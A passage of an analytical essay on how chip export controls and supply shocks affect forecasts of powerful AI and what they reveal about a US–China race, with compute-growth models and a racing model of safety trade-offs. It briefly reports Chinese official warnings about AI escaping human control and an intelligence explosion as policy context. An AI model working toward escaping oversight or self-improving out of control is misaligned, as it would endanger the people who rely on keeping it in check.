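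The model assumes that ordinary motives are equally strong in both states of the world, but military suspicion of China is probably stronger in a world with a hard race, which favours the information view. He may be right that nobody in the administration was thinking about superintelligence, but an official who restricts AI chips purely to keep them out of weapons is still treating AI as something two armed forces are competing over, and that competition could lead both sides to cut corners. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the hypothesis that Washington and Beijing will find it hard to cooperate when powerful AI arrives.

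A stronger sceptical objection is that everyone already knew about the rivalry, which limits how informative a new control can be. Suppose an observer thinks a hard race and a mild one are equally probable, and is 95% sure that a new control is coming. Even if the control is certain in a hard race, it must have a 90% chance in a mild one for the average to be 95%, so its likelihood ratio in favour of a hard race is at most about 1.11. A routine update to an existing rule may well be this predictable. The October 2022 rule probably was not, to judge by Wei Dai's surprise at how decisive and comprehensive it was. Surprise alone is not evidence of a hard race, though, because a rule can be equally unexpected whether the race is hard or mild.

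### One worry raising the others

The opposite mistake is to let an export control affect beliefs it has no bearing on. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) discusses a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, for instance to cool the planet). This is puzzling because one might expect the most worried experts to be the most willing to consider another option. Heninger guesses that many of them had a general sense of how badly things would go and answered each specific question to match it.

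Heninger suspects that something similar happens with AI. His list of nine questions includes how soon AGI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, how hard it is to teach an AI good values, and how hard it is to design and enforce good governance. People could reasonably link some of these, but it would be surprising if gloomy answers to all nine went together. He says he has only a vague impression that they do. He checked a few pairs of questions in a survey of machine learning researchers and saw no correlation, though the respondents were not the safety researchers he had in mind. He could not tell whether they had several detailed models or no model at all.

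The evidence for the bias is therefore thin, but the warning applies to chip news. An export control suggests that relations between the United States and China are bad. A gloomy reader might also raise their probability that alignment is hard and that governments can't control compute. But the export control is no evidence about how hard alignment is, because officials would have been just as likely to impose it if alignment were easy. And if Wei Dai was right, it is evidence that governments can control compute.

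Another invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose that in a hard race, catastrophe risk is 45% if governments can't control compute and 30% if they can, and that in a mild race the figures are 20% and 10%. If all four combinations are equally probable, total risk is about 26.3%. Governments then impose an export control that is 1.5 times as probable in a hard race as in a mild one, and 1.5 times as probable from a capable government as from an incapable one. Leaving timing aside, total risk rises to 27.2%. A reader who updates correctly on the race, but lets that bad news lower their estimate of the chance that governments are capable from 50% to 40%, ends up at 29.8%, an increase nearly four times the correct one.

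Heninger proposes answering specific questions independently, combining the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimating a probability of doom. The sum over states should be done in the same order. Some answers will still be correlated. For example, if AGI is easy to build, it will probably come soon and improve quickly, and both are reasons for concern. But AGI being easy to build would not explain why a government would also be unable to count chips.

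Writing down the likelihood ratios before the event would make the bias easier to catch. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses this century. Before an expected chip decision, a similar group could state how probable each outcome would be in a hard race and in a mild one. If a participant gave a new control a 70% chance in a hard race and 65% in a mild one, the ratio would be about 1.08, and the participant would have little reason to call the control alarming once it was announced.

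## How long a loss of chips delays AI

After working out what a chip event shows about governments, a forecaster still has to estimate how long it delays AI. McAleese roughly assumed that each year of alignment research reduces risk by 1 percentage point. At that rate, a three-month delay would reduce risk by a quarter of a point and a three-year delay by 3 points. News of a chip shortage rarely makes clear which of these is closer to the actual delay.

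Developers use compute to train AI models and to run experiments that lead to better algorithms, so losing chips slows both training and research. Two recent models of AI progress include both effects, one for a lasting slowdown in compute growth and the other for a sudden cut in the compute a developer can use.

### Slower growth in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

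The derivation starts from the assumption that time horizon, H, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Doubling A is then as good as doubling C, and

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

Algorithms improve through experiments. If X is the compute that developers spend on experiments, then

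growth of A ∝ X^e / A^b

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent e is the elasticity of research effort to compute for experiments, or how strongly the first responds to the second. The exponent b is how fast ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at e/b times that of X, because A^b then rises as fast as X^e. At recent growth rates, most of this adjustment takes only months.

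Finally, suppose developers always divide their total research compute, R, between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and X then grow as fast as R, so

growth of H = γ × (1 + e/b) × growth of R

Time horizon (H) and compute (R) both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the multiplier that relates the growth of R to the growth of H must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. With estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for e/b, the multiplier is about 0.89, so 10% more compute eventually raises time horizon by about 9%.

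This version leaves out human researchers, but adding them changes little. If a developer's staff kept growing as before, halving the growth of compute would lower the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. After each family was given its own starting level on each benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Llama's developers trained their large models on the same text as their small ones, which made inefficient use of compute for some of the models. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

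The test modestly supports the theory. It used 30 data points from only two model families, and the researchers measured Llama's time horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The lines also flatten slightly at the top, so extra compute may bring smaller gains as models get larger.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On that path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

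These dates depend on the assumption that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips. In the model, only compute limits algorithmic progress, so a developer with a million automated researchers and no extra chips would find better algorithms no faster than before.

That assumption may well be wrong. *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the chance at about 60% that software progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, after AI had fully automated AI research. A chip shortage before that point would still delay AI, but a later one might matter much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how chips could remain the limit even then. More capable models might need more experiments to make progress, so extra AI researchers would be of little use without more chips to run those experiments.

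Limits on chip supply could substantially slow algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), frontier developers gained far more from better algorithms than small developers did, because many of the improvements help mainly at large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that capability will depend more on algorithms if training compute stops growing fivefold a year. Both could be right, in which case developers would rely more on algorithmic progress just as it slowed.

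### A sudden cut

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. A 2026 calculation based on it estimates that if a developer lost nine-tenths of the compute it uses for training, experiments and automated research, its progress would be about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is relative to a developer whose compute stays at its old level, and it would be larger relative to one whose compute keeps growing.

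After a tenfold cut in its chips, a developer still has its best model and can go on improving it, though more slowly.

Many models of AI progress miss this difference. They multiply a developer's stock of training compute, meaning all it has ever used, by the quality of its current algorithms. Dividing that stock by ten to represent a loss of chips exaggerates the damage, because the developer's best AI system would become much worse overnight. Leaving the stock unchanged understates the damage, because each new algorithm then improves every past training run, as if the developer had repeated them all with the new method.

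The 2026 calculation avoids both errors by applying algorithms to the flow of compute, meaning the amount used each year. Let K be capability, measured as the total of past training after allowing for the quality of the algorithms used at the time. If T is the training compute used per year, K rises by T × A a year, so

growth of K = T × A / K

When T falls to a tenth of its previous level, the growth of K immediately falls to a tenth as well. It then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving and each unit of training achieves more. The recovery ends when K is growing as fast as A.

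Let N be how many times slower progress is after this recovery, when the developer reaches a given level of capability. Two effects determine N:

- With a tenth of the compute for experiments, research effort is 10^e times lower.
- Reaching the same capability with less training takes better algorithms. Because K and A grow at the same rate, the equation above implies that A must be 10/N times as high. That makes further ideas (10/N)^b times harder to find.

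Multiplying the two effects gives N = 10^e × (10/N)^b, and solving for N gives

N = 10^((e+b)/(1+b))

Suppose e is 0.5 and b is 1. The exponent is then 1.5/2, or 0.75, and N is about 5.6, so a year's progress takes 5.6 years. Research effort is 3.16 times lower and ideas are 1.78 times harder to find, which multiply to about 5.6. If ideas never got harder to find, N would be 3.16. If they got harder extremely quickly, better algorithms could not make up for any of the lost training, and N would approach 10.

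The median of 6 is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast software is improving now. The value of e comes from a poll of AI researchers. The estimate may also be too low, because it treats training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute.

The length of the delay depends on how much progress was left to make when compute was cut. A cut that makes progress 6 times slower adds ten years if powerful AI was two years away at the old level of compute, but only ten months if it was two months away.

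### From lost chips to lost months

A supply shock is usually much milder than a tenfold cut, because it reduces only the number of new chips, while those already in data centres keep running. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the value of OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. A developer whose compute grows at that rate goes from 100 units to 220 in a year. If a shock takes away 30% of the 120 new units, the developer ends the year with 184, which it would otherwise have reached 2.7 months earlier.

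If compute then stayed 2.7 months behind its old path, capability in the model by Whitfill and colleagues would also be 2.7 months behind once algorithms had adjusted. But the delay should shrink if factories return to their planned output. The developer would add another 264 units in the second year with or without the shock, so the missing 36 would be a smaller share of the total.

| Share of a year's new chips lost | Shortfall in compute at the end of the year | Delay at that point | Delay a year later |
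|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.9 months | 0.4 months |
| 30% | 16% | 2.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 27% | 4.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 100% | 55% | 12 months | 4.3 months |

These figures assume that no old chips wear out. They also show that a tenfold cut is extreme, because a developer growing at this rate would have to go almost three years without new chips before its compute was a tenth of what it had expected.

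At McAleese's rate, losing 30% of a year's new chips would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 points at first, and by about 0.1 points if powerful AI arrived a year later. Even weak evidence about how hard countries are racing could outweigh this effect.

Damage to the industry's ability to expand lasts longer. Epoch AI estimated how long developers wait for compute at different levels of spending:

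| What the developer needs | Spending on compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| To rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

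The wait grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Investors also have to wait longer to learn whether the last expansion paid off, so Epoch AI expects growth to slow even without a shock. If OpenAI kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035. Developers sometimes build faster than this. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years.

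The table also shows roughly how long it would take to replace what was lost. A developer that loses a shipment of chips may need about six months to replace it. Replacing a lost factory could take four or five years, which is why losing Taiwan's output would be much worse than any recent shortage.

### What happened in recent shortages

The packaging shortage that began in 2023 limited how fast the supply of AI chips could grow, but it did not reduce the amount of compute in use. Buyers waited tens of weeks for H100s, but TSMC still made 1 to 2 million of them in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The shortage may well have delayed AI compared with a world where TSMC had built more packaging lines in advance.

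The memory shortage of 2026 is more severe. By September 2026, contract buyers were paying $48 for one common memory chip that had cost them $8.70 eleven months earlier, Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies benefit from high prices, so they have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, but SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements.

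Memory makers have not cut production, however. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments rose by about 4%. Almost all of the increase in revenue therefore came from higher prices.

Helium is a better test of a true supply shock. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium until the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, adds that Iranian strikes damaged Qatari infrastructure and that Russia restricted its helium exports in April. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. According to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from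 46% four years earlier.

Chip factories have no affordable substitute for helium. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Yet Sophia Hayes, a chemist interviewed for the same article, had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Early in the year, SK Hynix said it had enough helium in stock and several suppliers. By July, the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

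Sales figures do not suggest that the output of AI chips fell. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier. Its total revenue was 20% higher than in the previous quarter, and the company expected a further rise to about $130 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Higher prices could explain part of the growth, but Nvidia's output could have fallen only if prices had more than doubled in a year.

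A forecaster who moved their forecast for powerful AI several months later because of the helium news would therefore have overreacted. The memory shortage might even be a reason to expect powerful AI slightly sooner, if it shows that developers are buying more than chipmakers expected.

### Who goes without

AI chip makers got through these shortages largely because they can outbid almost everyone else. A company that can't finish an expensive AI server without a memory chip may be willing to pay far more for it than a phone maker would. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have all moved capacity from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from CSIS, where Gregory Allen works, reports that SK Hynix moved the most and that its profit margins rose as it did so.

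Other buyers have absorbed the loss. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026, and Apple has reportedly cut its component orders for the latest iPhones. Less profitable uses of helium, such as party balloons, can also shrink before chip factories have to use less of it.

Suppose AI chips use a share a of some input and a shock removes a share f of the supply. If AI buyers outbid everyone else, they lose nothing until f is greater than 1 − a. After that, the share of their needs that they can't meet is

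(f + a − 1) / a

If AI chips use 10% of an input, a 30% loss of its supply does not affect them. If they use 80%, they lose 12.5% of what they need, and if they use all of it, they lose 30%. The same loss is therefore much worse when it affects an input that only AI chips use, such as high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced packaging.

This protection is weakening for memory. AI servers and other business uses now take most DRAM output, so phone and computer makers have less left to give up. A factory fire that would hardly have affected AI developers in 2023 could leave them with fewer chips in 2027. Buyers who are willing to pay more can also fail to get supply when governments ration exports or sellers can't deliver. Team Group's suppliers, for example, don't deliver all the memory they have contracted to sell it, so it has to buy the rest on the open market at a premium of 30% to 50%.

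Export controls also affect who gets chips when developers are bidding for a scarce supply. A chip that Nvidia can't sell to China will then probably go to an American developer. The control delays Chinese AI, but it may not delay the first powerful AI, and may even bring it slightly forward. An earthquake that destroyed the same number of chips should affect a forecast differently, because it would leave fewer chips for everyone.

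### Whether chip policy acts in time

One sceptical argument is that policies on chip production will hardly affect the outcome, however soon powerful AI arrives. If it arrives before about 2028, new factories will open too late to matter. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and started production there nearly five years later. If AI develops gradually, chips will tend to go wherever people can earn the most from them, and the countries that use AI best will gain more than those that make the chips. On this view, an export ban works like a tax, raising the price of chips in the target country without keeping them out.

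The argument is fairly convincing about subsidies for new factories, but it leaves out the years in between, and many forecasters expect powerful AI between 2028 and 2035. It also treats chips too much like oil, which many countries can produce and almost anyone can refine. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a developer can't easily rent as many as it needs.

Controls on finished chips act faster than factory subsidies because they redirect existing supply. A developer needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. A ban can therefore start to affect AI models within one to two and a half years. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer, and one imposed in 2025 might not affect AI models until around 2030.

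The person who made the sceptical argument accepted much of this when others raised it, and concluded that export controls on chips probably do matter. The doubts about policies on chip production remained, as did the point that a control that takes effect in 2030 doesn't help if powerful AI arrives in 2029. A new factory subsidy should therefore barely change a forecast for the next few years, but a new ban on chip sales could change the forecast for a particular country fairly soon.

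### What builds up during a delay

A delay is worth less if progress speeds up when it ends. If developers paused training for three years while their compute kept growing 2.2 times a year, they would resume with more than ten times as much compute. A chip shortage doesn't leave developers with this extra compute, only with any better algorithms researchers have found in the meantime.

The formula for a tenfold cut gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. At any given capability, the developer with less compute has algorithms 10/N times as good as it would otherwise have. If all its compute came back at once, progress would jump to 10/N times the normal pace, or about 1.7 times if N is 6. The 80% interval for N gives a range from about 1.25 to 2.9. The speedup would then fade, because the developer would already have found the easier ideas and would need more research for each new one.

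The jump to 1.7 times the normal pace is bad for safety, because a year's progress then takes about seven months and developers have less time to test each model before the next one. But the jump follows a cut far larger than any recent shortage. With the worked example's values of e and b, the end of a 16% shortfall in compute would speed up progress by only about 5%.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests the problem is more serious. In its simulations, unused improvements in software are the largest kind of overhang and the one that developers use up fastest. Estimates of algorithmic progress are consistent with a large stock of ideas. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of about 3.5 (95% interval roughly 2 to 37).

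These rates all come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they probably overstate how many ideas researchers would find without new chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many improvements work only at large scale. If so, researchers short of chips may not be able to tell which of their ideas are good. The overhang from a chip shortage is therefore likely to be smaller than the highest estimates imply, although a shortage that lasted several years could still end in a dangerous burst of AI progress.

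Shortages can also lead to a later surplus, because high prices encourage companies to build factories. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the memory industry could build too much capacity. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new memory factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and notes that past memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. If AI companies still want more compute by then, and can get enough processors and electricity, cheap memory could let them expand faster than they would have without the shortage.

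## What export controls show about the race between the United States and China

Even a fairly large loss of chips probably delays AI by only a few months, so an export control could easily matter more as evidence about the race between the United States and China than for the delay it causes. Two countries can be rivals in AI without racing, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a country as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would try to slow developers in other countries and avoid anything that slows its own.

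An export control does only the second of these. A racing government would probably impose one, but so might a government that makes its own companies develop AI carefully.

### Why a race would raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

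A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity here includes fear, so a government with no ill will towards its rival could still have a high e if it expected the winner to dominate everyone else.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e) on average. It therefore prefers to overtake if

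s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ / e

The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if its safety level is above Δ/e, the second team will cut corners and overtake. So the leader settles at

safety level = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Safety rises with the size of the lead and falls with enmity. The formula for average risk also depends on how much capability varies between teams. If it varies widely, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

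| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in safety could decide the winner. This complicates compute governance, since counting a rival's chips reveals a good deal about its capability. But two governments that wanted to stop racing would need the same information to check that each was keeping its promises. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

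The percentages mean little by themselves, because nobody can measure enmity on the same scale as capability. The model also leaves out any chance to negotiate during the race. Its more useful result is that enmity can cancel the safety benefit of a lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how competition lowers safety. Politicians and companies argue that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, a bargain Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters had warned that without it the country would lose the AI race to China. Companies have a financial reason to make this argument whether or not they believe it, and it can weaken safety rules either way.

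### A wider lead and more enmity

Suppose the United States leads China by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. The American safety level is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. An export control then slows China and widens the lead by half, to 0.3. It also convinces each government that the other means to dominate it, which doubles enmity to 0.8. Safety falls to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the risk rises to 62.5%.

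Below the maximum, this control reduces safety to three-quarters of its former level, because 1.5/2 is 0.75. In general, a control makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

The result is different for a leader that is far ahead. With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain complete safety, and it still can after the control raises the lead to 0.9 and enmity to 0.8. So the effect on enmity matters more when the American lead is smaller. According to figures Abiri cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

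The second-place team may also be another American company, in which case slowing China doesn't widen the gap between first and second. The risk could still fall if China dropped out altogether. In the model, with enmity at 1 and capabilities public, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 75% to 67%. But an export control is unlikely to remove China from the race.

### Signs of a race

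The relevant likelihood ratio for each event in the record is the probability of the event if both governments are racing, divided by its probability if they are not.

The October 2022 rule is moderately good evidence of a race on the American side. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, traces it to the National Security Council's view that advanced chips would drive AI progress, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Many experts then thought AI would keep improving as developers used more data, larger models and more computing time. Miller's account partly answers the objection from the 2022 forum debate that ordinary military motives could explain the rule. But officials can care about AI progress without trying to reach AGI first, and the rule is hardly evidence about China's aims. The 2023 and 2024 tightenings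 add less evidence of a race, because a government with any serious reason for the first rule would probably have closed its loopholes.

The wording of the November 2026 rule is weak evidence that officials think superintelligence is near. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Companies can already buy these chips, and earlier rules called the same technology artificial intelligence, so the new phrase seems to be mostly a change of label.

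The rule's authorship is more informative. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write one of the bureau's rules. Senior officials evidently cared about the subject. But the Treasury is an odd author for a rule about winning a race to AGI, so economic bargaining may have been part of the motive.

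Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. The rule already counts linked data centres together, so the low limit isn't needed to stop companies from splitting a large order between sites. A government that cared only about who reaches AGI first could have set the limit much higher. The rule looks more like a broad effort to hold back Chinese computing. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handled diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. That pressure could have led to the rule even if officials' beliefs about AI had not changed.

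On 3 December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, to the United States. The United States had extended its own export controls to high-bandwidth memory the day before. Any government that wanted to deter further restrictions might have retaliated this way, so the ban is weak evidence about how China views AGI. The draft controls on 23 AI technologies that China published in October 2026 are somewhat better evidence. They would limit what Chinese companies can export, and a government should be more willing to accept those limits if it thinks AI will determine which country dominates. But the draft could also give China bargaining leverage going into a summit.

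China's official complaints are almost no evidence of its interest in AGI, because it would probably have complained in much the same way if it had none. The foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry objected that the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries complained about trade, supply chains and the treatment of Chinese companies. China had also objected strongly in October, when the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Actual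 countermeasures would be more informative, especially if they were expensive for China.

### Reversals, sales and summits

The American reversals of 2025 are evidence against a race, but some are stronger evidence than others. The diffusion rule mostly restricted countries other than China, so withdrawing it showed little about Washington's attitude to Beijing. The government also suspended a September 2025 rule on companies affiliated with blacklisted firms. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Suspending the rule within six weeks of publishing it suggests that officials were willing to trade it for something else.

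The decisions on the H20 and H200 matter most, because they allowed China to buy better chips directly. If American officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, 25% of the proceeds would be far too little to justify helping their main rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. This seems right, although officials may have hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

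The official reasons barely help us choose between these explanations. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified looser rules on the H200 by citing the need to preserve American leadership in AI. In November it justified tighter rules on data centres by citing national security and, again, American leadership. If officials give much the same reason for opposite decisions, that reason has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

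Congress also shapes American policy. While the president was relaxing controls, Congress was working on the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations. Chatham House criticises the resulting inconsistency and warns that allies can't plan around it. China can't either. If Washington can't keep to one export policy for a year, Beijing may doubt that it would keep to an agreement on AI. The reversals therefore lower the probability of a determined race by more than they raise the probability of lasting cooperation.

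China's response to the H200 is some of the best evidence that it isn't racing toward AGI. Brookings reports that Beijing approved some imports, with conditions designed to continue its push for self-reliance. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have bought every H200 it could get. China might still be preparing for a longer race with its own chips.

The summits are weaker evidence, since American and Soviet leaders also held summits while their countries built thousands of nuclear weapons. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect. The next day he said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting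 is short and adds little detail. It is mildly reassuring that Xi went ahead with the meeting, since Beijing had threatened to retaliate only days before (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

Chinese official writing about loss of control over AI could be evidence either way. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before American researchers' warnings drew wide attention in China. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan,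 who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason not to race, but it must also believe that AI could become extremely powerful, which is the main reason to race. As jacquesthibs points out, *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Chinese companies do not seem to be slowing down either, since Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The essay makes both a race and an agreement more likely than they would be if Chinese leaders saw AI as an ordinary industry.

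### Combining the evidence

These likelihood ratios are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably choose others. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis that both governments are racing.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| American tightenings, 2022–2024 | 2 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 1.5 |
| Chinese minerals controls and draft AI technology controls | 1.3 |
| American reversals of 2025, apart from the H200 | 0.7 |
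| H200 approval with a revenue share | 0.5 |
| Chinese conditions on H200 imports | 0.7 |
| Summits and talk of guardrails | 0.8 |
| Chinese official writing on loss of control | 0.9 |

If the events are independent, we can multiply the ratios, which gives about 0.69. An observer who started at 50% would then put the probability that both governments are racing at about 41%. This small shift is not robust, since changing the ratio for the H200 from 0.5 to 0.8 puts the probability at about 52%. The events are also not really independent, because one president's liking for deals could explain both the H200 approval and most of the other reversals. Counting those two rows as a single event with a ratio of 0.5 leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%.

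The record is therefore poor evidence for an all-out race, even though it contains a dramatic control nearly every year. Someone who looked only at the tightenings and the Chinese controls would have multiplied just the first three ratios and raised the probability of such a race from 50% to about 80%.

The two governments could also be hostile to each other without racing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that hostility would still lower safety if developers were close in capability.

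### What officials expected from AI

The H200 approval is less surprising if officials did not expect superintelligence soon. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was giving away its advantage. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman argued that chip policy depends largely on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or plateaus. If superintelligence is close and hard to copy, and China is racing, they think controls should be as tight as the government can enforce.

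In February 2026, Brookings accepted this framing but thought a plateau more likely. It argued that gains from scaling AI had stalled, that the leading language models were becoming interchangeable, and that future gains would come from useful applications. In that case, delaying China by a few years would give the United States no decisive advantage, while controls would cut American companies out of the largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers. The article also cited GLM-5, which Zhipu had built entirely on Chinese chips, as a sign that controls were not very effective.

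AI progress did not plateau. During 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and took over a growing share of AI research. By the article's reasoning, the case for loosening export controls is now much weaker, although the doubts about whether the controls work do not depend on a plateau.

The argument still helps interpret what officials did. If they approved the H200 because they expected AI progress to plateau, the approval was evidence of what they believed in December 2025, but much weaker evidence of how they would act once they expected superintelligence. They might start racing as soon as they changed their minds. The November 2026 rule is consistent with that possibility, because the same administration tightened its controls after a year of rapid progress, but pressure from Congress explains the timing about as well. A better test would be whether the government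 now restricts direct H200 sales too.

### The case against racing

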